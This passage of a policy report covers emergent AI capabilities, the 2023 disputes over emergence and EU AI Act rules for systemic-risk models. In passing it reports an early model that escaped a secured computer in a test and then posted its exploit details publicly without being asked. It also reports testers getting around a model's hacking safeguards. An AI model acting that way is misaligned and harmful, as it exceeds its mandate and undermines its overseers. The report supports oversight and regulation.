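There are two indirect clues. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing the hacking skills of Opus 4.7, its next release after Mythos Preview, during training. The company evidently thought it might be able to change these skills without changing everything else, which better fits Millidge's picture. The other clue is the gap between the early version of Mythos Preview and the one partners received. Both versions come from the same model, so much of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 probably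 came from the later stages of training rather than from its size. But those stages could have consisted of ordinary programming tasks.

Progress at other laboratories cannot settle the question yet. GPT-5.5 came close to the early version of Mythos Preview within weeks, but OpenAI could have got there through general progress or through security training. Millidge expects open models to reach a similar level within a year of the announcement, and Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in May, expected models at that level to be widely available in 6 to 12 months. Since both sides predict that the skill will spread quickly, its spread will not show which is right.

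Anthropic could answer the question by publishing the list of training tasks, or by testing copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training. A better test would be to train two copies of the same pre-trained model, one with security tasks and one without, and compare them. Outsiders can test only part of Millidge's claim. If someone trained an existing open model on hacking and it matched Mythos Preview, this would show that direct training is enough to reach that level, but not that Anthropic had used it.

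The answer affects who can predict such an ability. If hacking skill follows from coding skill, anyone can use public coding scores as an early warning. If it comes from targeted exercises, the developer knows what it is training for, but outsiders will be surprised whenever a company adds a new kind of exercise. In either case the skill is emergent in the design sense, because nobody wrote it into the model. This comparison can't show whether it is emergent in the scaling sense, because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview probably differ in data and training as well as size.

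### In what sense it was a surprise

Hardly anyone who followed the field could have been surprised that a model learned to hack. In 2021, Steinhardt had named hacking as an ability that might arrive too suddenly for people to respond, and companies and governments had been testing for it for years. Scores were also rising quickly. On Cybench, a set of challenges from security competitions, Anthropic's best result with ten attempts per challenge rose from 35.9% in February 2025 to 76.5% that autumn. Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic gave it, on every attempt. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as a notable jump in its own right.

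Anthropic gave a public warning even of the step from finding flaws to exploiting them. When it reported the two Firefox successes in March 2026, it wrote that the gap between these skills was unlikely to last "very long". Its staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so this was not much of a forecast. Outsiders had only the two successes in several hundred attempts to go on. They could reasonably have guessed that more would follow, but not that there would be 181 a month later.

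People got the date and size of the jump wrong. Someone extending the trend on Epoch's index would have expected this level of skill about seven months later than it came. That error is small compared with the forecasts of mathematical breakthroughs that were off by decades, but it matters for defence. Seven months is longer than the 135 days that Anthropic allows between reporting a flaw to a software maker and publishing the details. With an accurate forecast, defenders could have completed a full round of reporting and repair before the model existed.

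The size of the jump depends on the test. In a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model. That lead is big, but much smaller than the one on the Firefox test. A forecaster who predicted each score separately could have been nearly right about one and very wrong about the other.

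The restricted release made up for some of the missing warning time by giving defenders about nine weeks before the public got access to a comparable model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same parameters as Mythos 5 but routes requests that look like hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8. In testing before the release, AISI found ways around these safeguards that sometimes allowed several steps of an attack but did not reliably allow a complete one. Project Glasswing has since changed from a fixed group of partners into a scheme with three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

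In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, and then, surprisingly, it posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first gave them to its staff, because its automated tests could not reproduce long working sessions on computers connected to a network.

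## Chemistry, Bengali and a congressional letter in 2023

People had been arguing publicly about emergence for three years by the time Anthropic called Mythos Preview's hacking skills emergent. In March 2023, a US senator warned that ChatGPT had taught itself chemistry. In April, the television programme *60 Minutes* said a Google model had picked up Bengali, a language it "was not trained to know". In December, six members of Congress wrote that a statistical analysis had debunked a finding of emergent capabilities. The senator and the programme made emergence sound almost magical. The members of Congress dismissed it, but the critique they cited was about something else.

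### The senator's tweet

On 26 March 2023, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, tweeted that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" and warned, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Murphy wrote that nobody had programmed it to learn the subject, but that it "decided to teach itself" and then shared its knowledge with anyone who asked.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who co-wrote the Krakauer paper on emergence, replied that every sentence was incorrect. Her *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* explains that ChatGPT contains no agent that could decide to learn anything. OpenAI trained it to model the statistics of a huge body of text, and a lot of that text was about chemistry.

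The "every sentence" criticism was a little harsh. Murphy was roughly right that nobody had programmed the model to learn chemistry, since nobody at OpenAI wrote the rules of chemistry into it. The skill is therefore emergent in the design sense. His serious mistakes were leaving out the chemistry texts the model was trained on and describing the program as having a will of its own.

Murphy probably got the idea from a talk. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* cites an unnamed source close to the matter, who traced the tweet to a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the harms of social media and AI. The center's *The AI Dilemma* dates the talk to 9 March 2023. According to a transcript from The Singju Post, the speakers said that language models had "silently taught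 themselves research-grade chemistry" and that ChatGPT was better at it than many systems built for the purpose. They said people had discovered this only a week or so earlier, when over 100 million people already had access.

If that talk was the source, Murphy's tweet exaggerated it. Harris and Raskin had told their audience that they were not claiming the models had minds or goals of their own, so the word "decided" was Murphy's. They had also said "we just shipped that ability", which at least attributes the release to people, while in the tweet ChatGPT made the knowledge available by itself. But the phrase "taught themselves" was already in the talk. The speakers named no study when they made the chemistry claim, so it can't be traced any further.

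Without the claim of self-teaching, the chemistry example describes an ability that a model had before anyone found it. Step-by-step prompting had already revealed such an ability in GPT-3. Some of the talk's other material was sounder, including the jumps in arithmetic scores and the results of Steinhardt's forecasting contest.

Murphy did not accept the correction. He replied that it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech" (Gizmodo, 2023). He said that "taught itself" was shorthand, and accused the critics of using ridicule to bully policymakers away from regulating new technology. Melanie Mitchell found the accusation strange, because many of those critics wanted the same transparency and accountability from technology companies that Murphy did. Meredith Broussard, who studies technology at New York University, was more forgiving and told Gizmodo that the senator was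 "learning in public".

Murphy's main worry, that people were handing over many human functions to AI without a proper debate, doesn't depend on whether any ability is emergent. But the shorthand that ChatGPT taught itself chemistry matters for regulation, because it implies that there is nobody to question. If OpenAI trained the model on chemistry texts, a senator can ask which texts, and whether anyone tested its chemistry before release.

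Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House on AI, had a different objection. He complained to VentureBeat that talk of alien intelligence was drawing attention away from harm that was already happening. His example was tax enforcement, where an automated decision system had led to Black taxpayers being audited at three times the rate of white taxpayers. He thought Murphy was "genuinely concerned" but had fallen for what he suspected was an organised campaign of fear-mongering. He pointed to presentations in Washington and San Francisco and to newspaper opinion pieces, but said he did not know who was behind the campaign.

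### What PaLM had read

CBS broadcast its *60 Minutes* segment on 16 April. According to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, the narrator called emergent properties the most mysterious issue in AI and said that some systems were "teaching themselves skills". The narrator's example was a Google program that had adapted on its own after being prompted in the language of Bangladesh. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that after "very few amounts of prompting in Bengali", the program could "translate all of Bengali".

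The narrator, not Manyika, said that the model was not trained to know Bengali. Manyika did not say that it had never seen the language. *Google AI teaches itself Bangla*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Business Standard, soon attributed the narrator's sentence to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

BuzzFeed News identified the program as PaLM and reported the reply of Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had once co-led Google's AI ethics team (and is not the Mitchell who answered Murphy). She pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM lists Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. This sounds like almost nothing, but PaLM's training data were enormous. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, a study of that data for which Google gave them access, put the total at 780 billion tokens. If the percentage is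 a share of tokens, then

780 billion × 0.00026 ≈ 203 million tokens of Bengali

Even if a Bengali word took four tokens on average, that would be about 50 million words, equal to 500 novels of 100,000 words each.

PaLM's training data also contained translations. At a Google conference in 2022, Pichai had said that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". A month after the *60 Minutes* broadcast, Briakou and colleagues reported finding 43,046 such pairs in the data, and over 30 million pairs across the 44 languages they studied. They used software to find passages that mixed English with another language, then searched each passage for pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The pairs came from ordinary documents, such as a scientific abstract printed in two languages, and had not been added deliberately.

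The software makes mistakes, probably more in Bengali than in French, so some of the 43,046 pairs will be bad translations or not translations at all. The researchers checked the French pairs by training a separate translation program on them, and it did nearly as well as one trained on the same number of standard examples. They did not check the Bengali pairs this way. Still, nearly all of them would have to be false for Pichai's statement to be close to true.

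Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to Manyika's claim as well as the narrator's. She called the phrase about translating "all of Bengali" an "unscoped, unsubstantiated claim" and asked how anyone had tested it. Manyika mentioned no test on the programme, but Briakou and colleagues had PaLM translate 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia. Its results from English into Bengali are below, with quality measured by chrF, which compares short runs of characters with those in a human translation and has a maximum of 100.

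| Prompt | Output in the right language | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Languages named in English, no examples | 66.5% | 27.8 |
| Each language named in that language, no examples | 99.5% | 43.5 |
| Languages named in English, five solved examples | 100% | 47.2 |

Manyika was right that a little prompting made a big difference. With the plainest prompt, PaLM answered in the wrong language about a third of the time, and writing the name of the language in Bengali script fixed most of that. But the best result was well short of "all of Bengali". PaLM scored 70.7 translating from English into French with five examples, far above its best Bengali score, although scores in different languages are not strictly comparable.

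Google spokesman Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed to have trained PaLM without Bengali. It had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions. Post said those abilities were emergent.

This is a much smaller claim than the one on television, and it is mostly correct. PaLM's training data included plenty of Bengali and thousands of apparent translations, but Google had no stage of training meant to teach it to translate. Its translation ability is therefore emergent in the design sense. The segment offers no evidence that it is emergent in the scaling sense, which would require a comparison with smaller versions of PaLM.

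Briakou and colleagues also measured how much the accidental translations helped. They trained small models on a sample of PaLM's data, then trained others on the same mixture with the translations replaced by other bilingual text. Passages containing translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples. The models were scored on translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, using BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Removing the passages cut a 1-billion-parameter model's average score from 12.5 to 5.1, but an 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Larger models seem to need explicit translations less, perhaps because they make better use of weaker clues. Nobody repeated the experiment at PaLM's full size of 540 billion parameters, so it remains unclear how much of its ability to translate Bengali came from those 43,046 pairs.

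### A letter about research grants

The House letter of 14 December 2023 was mainly about research grants. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, and four colleagues wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would give grants to outside researchers, and the members wanted to know how it would choose the recipients.

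The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) quotes the committee leaders' complaint that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from expert criticism. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) lists what they wanted NIST to avoid funding, including evaluation methods that lack validity and research that companies keep secret. The leaders praised NIST's work on AI and asked for a briefing, but did not ask it to stop funding safety research.

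As an example of poor work, the members mentioned an analysis that had found emergent capabilities in language models and said that it had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Their footnotes do not support this. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the work they list as debunked, describes how well an early version of GPT-4 did on a wide variety of tasks that Microsoft researchers gave it. The critique they cite, the mirage paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, is about whether scores jump as models get larger.

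The mirage paper could hardly have debunked what *Sparks* reported about GPT-4. None of its experiments used that model, and the Microsoft researchers did not base their case on a curve of scores against model size.

Melanie Mitchell had made a better objection to *Sparks* in the spring, when an open letter calling for a pause in AI development relied on the Microsoft study. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because they had access to neither the version of GPT-4 that the researchers had tested nor its training data. The committee did not want NIST to fund research with this kind of secrecy.

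CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later corrected both the television programme and the committee in an explainer on emergence. It pointed out that no scientific definition of emergence had ever included models teaching themselves. It also noted, in response to the letter, that Wei and colleagues had already raised the problem with metrics in their 2022 survey of emergent abilities.

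CSET thought the committee had called that survey debunked, but the footnote cites *Sparks*. CSET therefore corrected the strength of the claim but missed the mix-up. Even if the committee had meant the survey, "debunked" is a stronger claim than the conference version of the mirage paper makes.

The example was a small part of the letter, and neither the press release nor Nextgov's article mentions it. Two months later, the research institute Data & Society cited the letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) to support telling NIST that AI safety methods, and claims about AI in general, "are contested and lack scientific validity". It used this to argue for building better methods.

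The members also warned in the letter that it could take years to develop good tests of trustworthiness that work across successive generations of models, and they concluded that NIST should not rush. Under Steinhardt's lead-time argument, this is a reason to begin early, because the time institutions need to respond includes the time needed to build tests. The two conclusions are compatible only if someone starts the work before the need for it is obvious.

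### Surprise and responsibility

Bender and Margaret Mitchell saw more than a factual mistake in the Bengali story. *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes* (Bjarnason, 2023) excerpts a post in which Bender argued that a company that creates ignorance about its training data will naturally find its system's performance surprising. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* reports Mitchell's suspicion that Google did not know what was in its data and had an incentive not to find out. On this view, calling a capability "emergent" can flatter a developer that has failed to check its training data.

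They also thought the word shifted responsibility. When Pelley asked Pichai why Google had released a system it did not fully understand, Pichai said that nobody fully understands the human mind either. Bender called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand", since companies do not release human minds as products. Two weeks before the broadcast, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots*, an earlier paper about language models, had said in a statement that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted the law to make companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures.

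The critics are right that disclosure could have prevented part of the mystery. Briakou and colleagues found that, across the 44 languages, the amount of text in a language closely predicted the number of passages containing translations (a correlation of 0.94). Anyone at Google who had counted the Bengali documents could have guessed that they included thousands of translations, and Pichai need not have said otherwise.

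But Google could not have predicted from the training data alone how well PaLM would translate. The 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models were trained on the same examples. With five sample translations in the prompt, their average scores for translating the 29 least common languages, including Bengali, into English were 0.8 and 6.6. The full PaLM scored 35.4, with much more training as well as more parameters. A complete list of the training documents would therefore have shown that PaLM did not learn Bengali from nothing, but not how large a model has to be to handle Bengali well.

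Some critics went further and denied that these systems learn much at all. The Daily Beast compared ChatGPT to the predictive text on a phone, and Bender told Gizmodo that such systems are designed to mimic human communication, not to understand or reason. That position looks much weaker after the mathematical proofs of 2026, but the argument about responsibility doesn't depend on it. A developer who chooses the data, the training and the release date is as responsible for a system that reasons as for one that only imitates, and arguably more so.

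The critics also disagreed with people like Harris and Raskin about priorities. Venkatasubramanian wanted policymakers to deal with present harms before hypothetical ones, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Gizmodo that hype distracts from the whole industry's dependence on a handful of firms. Exaggeration does draw attention away from these problems, because legislators have limited time. But if Steinhardt is right about how slowly institutions respond, waiting for a harm to appear guarantees a late response to any that develops quickly. Raskin gave an example of such a hypothetical harm in the talk behind Murphy's tweet. He described asking a GPT model to find a flaw in an email server's code and write a program to exploit it, which it did. This was only one anecdote, but it involved the ability that would cause the most alarm three years later.

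CSET argues that the policy concern is still valid despite the bad examples. It says that abilities developers don't predict are "neither magical nor inexplicable", but that people have only a limited ability to foresee them. For many dangerous tasks, nobody knows which metric would show smooth improvement. CSET's example is an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which teams spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with the help of a language model and some without. The models of the time did not seem to help, but no obvious partial-credit score, measured on small models, would show when a future model will. It also took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run such trials, so even finding out what an existing model could do was slow.

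Disclosure and forecasting therefore address different problems, and neither replaces the other. CSET had imagined a model that suddenly became able to find and exploit critical software flaws, and thought this would be harder to handle than gradual progress. Mythos Preview came close to that case in 2026. Outsiders still cannot determine where its skill came from because they don't have a list of its training tasks.

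## The EU AI Act and rules for models whose abilities are not known in advance

Product rules are usually based on what a product is for. A regulator can check whether a drug treats the illness on its label, or whether a car stops in time. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, and its developer may not know everything it can do when it goes on sale. In 2023, researchers and governments began working out how to regulate such models, and the European Union then wrote rules for them into law.

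### The unexpected capabilities problem

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early blueprint for regulating frontier models. Its 24 authors worked at universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper uses the term "unexpected capabilities problem" to mean that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, both during development and after release. It gives three reasons: particular abilities can improve suddenly even when overall performance improves smoothly, nobody can test a model on every possible task, and users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

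Unpredictable abilities are a worse problem because developers cannot fully control what people do with a model, and because models spread quickly. In February 2023, Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. If someone later found a dangerous ability in a model that had spread this way, nobody could withdraw the model.

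Many AI rules at the time focused on sensitive uses, such as policing or running power stations. Anderljung and colleagues thought this would miss some of the worst risks, because criminals and hostile states could exploit an ability that nobody knew about and would not seek approval first. They wanted rules for developers instead, covering training, release and the period afterwards. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, and repeat a lighter assessment regularly, perhaps every three months.

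They also suggested limiting how much more compute a new model could use than the largest model already known to be safe. This would make forecasting easier, because a small error in a fitted trend matters less over a shorter extrapolation.

The mirage paper by Schaeffer and colleagues had come out a few months before, and Anderljung and colleagues answered it in an appendix. Like Wei, they argued that an all-or-nothing measure, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, is often the one that matters. A smoother measure might help forecast that result, but nobody knows beforehand which one to choose.

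The case for regulation would hold even if every jump in ability came from the metric rather than the model, as long as developers could not forecast the scores that matter. Better forecasting would weaken the case, and Anderljung and colleagues call for more research on forecasting.

Governments took up the same concern in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed on a text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It attributes the risks of frontier models partly to capabilities that are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", and it singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Specific abilities were hard to predict, but poor understanding does not always prevent prediction, since OpenAI had predicted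 GPT-4's loss without understanding how the model worked. The declaration created no legal duties, and the countries mainly promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies.

### Which models the Act covers

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties.

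The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through the products that people build on the models.

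There are three ways for a model to fall into this class under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act:

1. Its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total. The law then presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.
2. Benchmarks or other suitable technical methods show that it has them, whatever its training compute.
3. The Commission, the EU's executive body, designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

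When designating models, the Commission considers criteria besides compute. *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of this part of the Act, lists the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the first or second condition, or of learning that it will. Under *Article 52*, the provider can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. If the Commission has designated a model, its provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

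Once a model is in the class, its provider must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model do harm. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires the provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

A test based on foreseeable harm is hard to apply to abilities that nobody has foreseen. The Act's compute threshold partly avoids this problem, because a model can exceed it before anyone has identified any dangerous abilities, and the provider must then look for them.

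### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Lawmakers gave this reason in *Recital 112*, an explanatory note to the Act (also on Mishcon de Reya's site), where they noted that developers plan training carefully and allocate the compute upfront.

A common rule of thumb is enough for a first estimate:

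training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. The training compute calculated from these numbers is 2.5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which agrees with the published figure and is a quarter of the EU's threshold.

Anderljung and colleagues had discussed a similar threshold, ten times higher at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They liked it because it was simple and objective, and because anyone who could afford such a run could also afford to comply. They estimated that the compute alone would cost around $100 million or more. A threshold also reassures small companies and university researchers that the rules do not apply to them.

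But they offered it with little confidence. Models trained with more compute generally have broader and stronger abilities, but no evidence ties any particular dangerous ability to 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They found none of the definitions they considered "fully satisfying".

### Two models on either side of the line

Imagine two companies that train similar models on the same amount of text:

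| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 120 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute | 9.0×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1.08×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | No | Yes |

Company B can make this calculation before it starts training. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the training run will exceed the threshold, and then evaluate the model and address its risks. Company A has only the basic duties, unless tests show high-impact capabilities or the Commission decides otherwise.

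The two models would be hard to tell apart. Under the simple scaling law from the start of this report, with an exponent of 0.05, 20% more compute lowers the loss by less than 1%. Any numerical limit, such as a speed limit, treats some nearly identical cases differently. More seriously, Model A could easily be the more dangerous of the two, for three reasons.

The first is better algorithms. If company A's training method is twice as efficient as company B's, its 9.0×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training is equivalent to 1.8×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with company B's method. Model A would then be clearly better than Model B and still be below the threshold.

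Reinforcement learning can also make a model much more capable without adding much compute. The Act includes this stage in its count of training compute, but it counts every operation equally, regardless of how much it improves the model. Suppose company A uses 5×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on reinforcement learning, bringing its total to 9.5×10<sup>24</sup>. The model is still below the threshold but may be far better at maths and programming. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same pre-training loss, but o1 scored much higher on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

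The threshold also leaves out the compute used to run a model. If a model succeeds at a hacking task 3% of the time, a user who lets it try 50 times has a 78% chance of at least one success, and a program can check which attempt worked. A model can also use more compute on a single answer by reasoning for longer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes longer reasoning as a source of particularly large gains in maths, software engineering and science. It says that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although larger training runs still help.

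The Commission can designate Model A even though its training compute is below the threshold. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But officials or the scientific panel first have to learn that the model is unusually capable, and they will learn this late if users discover the ability months after release. If company A has published the parameters by then, other people can keep using and training their copies whatever the Commission decides.

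### Should the threshold rise or fall?

In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety guidance for these models were already worried about the threshold. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter* and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they say they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties. The threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cite estimates that it will cover hundreds within a few years. France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to spare local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

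Anderljung and colleagues had proposed that a compute threshold might fall over time according to a formula, because the same compute produces a more capable model as algorithms improve.

These proposals conflict because they have different aims. If the law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise as companies train larger ones. Suppose that each year training efficiency doubles and the compute used to train the largest models quadruples. After three years, the threshold would need to be about 1.3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to meet the first aim and 6.4×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly 500 times as high, to meet the second.

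The Act's definition favours the second aim, because it refers to the most advanced models. That aim makes sense if society adapts, for example by repairing the software flaws that last year's models could exploit. It makes less sense for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make one remains dangerous after a better model comes out.

Raising the threshold would also let more models like Model A fall outside the presumption, so the Commission would have to rely more on tests and designation. Yet it has given these less attention. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed the review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and ranked work on the systemic-risk criteria lower.

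The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the figure as "currently under review". The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> in the official text of 27 July 2026.

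### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act gives little detail on how to look for risks that nobody has identified. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the law. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

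The chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also follow a structured process to identify other risks, using information about similar models, past incidents and near misses.

Measure 3.2 is the main provision for abilities that nobody has listed in advance. Besides tests for known dangers, signatories must do open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The chapter's glossary does not define "emergent", a term already used in physics and machine learning. In practice, testers have to explore the model without a fixed set of questions. This approach suits the search for an ability like in-context learning, which no existing test would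 have revealed. However, testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so failing to find an unexpected ability is weak evidence that the model has none.

Companies have to make forecasts about known dangers. Under Measure 4.1, a company divides each of the four named risks into tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. Under Measure 1.1, it then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

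A distribution is much more useful here than a single date. Suppose a company needs six months to build the safeguards for the next tier. Its best guess is that it will reach that tier in a year, but it sees a 20% chance of getting there within six months. Even if it starts work today, it has a 20% chance of being late, which a single date would have hidden. The forecast gives the company and the regulator the lead time that Steinhardt argues for, provided it is reasonably accurate and somebody acts on it.

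Because such estimates are often wrong, companies must add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must cover improvements after the assessment and "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments". Under-elicitation means that testers failed to bring out everything the model could do, as with GPT-3 before step-by-step prompting. Considering past accuracy is sensible, because a company that has repeatedly reached dangerous levels of ability seven months earlier than it forecast should start preparing at least seven months sooner.

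The chapter also covers abilities that appear only after release. Under Measure 3.5, companies should keep gathering information about what their models can do. Suggested methods include collecting feedback from users, paying people who find faults, and watching public forums, software repositories and known malware. Companies must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need those versions because they could otherwise mistake a model's refusal to answer for an inability to answer.

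The company must update its risk report if a model's abilities change materially through further training, new tools or more compute per answer. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. These provisions cover much of what the compute threshold misses, but they apply only to models already in the class, so Company A has no duty to follow them.

One recital applies the precautionary principle to risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". Under it, companies should consider current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks, so a company cannot ignore a danger just because its present model does not pose it.

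The chapter also requires a company to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a high-level description of its training method and data before release. The company must also report any scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving models. Outsiders lack this information, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Mythos Preview was trained to hack or picked up the skill as a by-product of other training, but a regulator with enough detail about the training could find out. A high-level description may not be enough, but the AI Office can ask for more.

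### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, a year after these duties took effect, the Commission has been able to punish companies that ignore them. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company that takes in $65 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in September 2026, 3% is nearly $2 billion. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

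The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, left these rules largely alone. The Commission's edition of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and none are in the articles on classifying models with systemic risk and notifying the Commission about them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

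Most of the companies concerned have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the exceptions include Meta, which did not sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

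The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and keep its stronger powers in reserve. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

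By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. It asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

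The AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results itself. Such checks require staff, and the office's evaluation unit had 36 shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI safety unit. They also wanted a separate team to follow developments at the frontier, because this was then "nobody's job".

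### A contested idea of systemic risk

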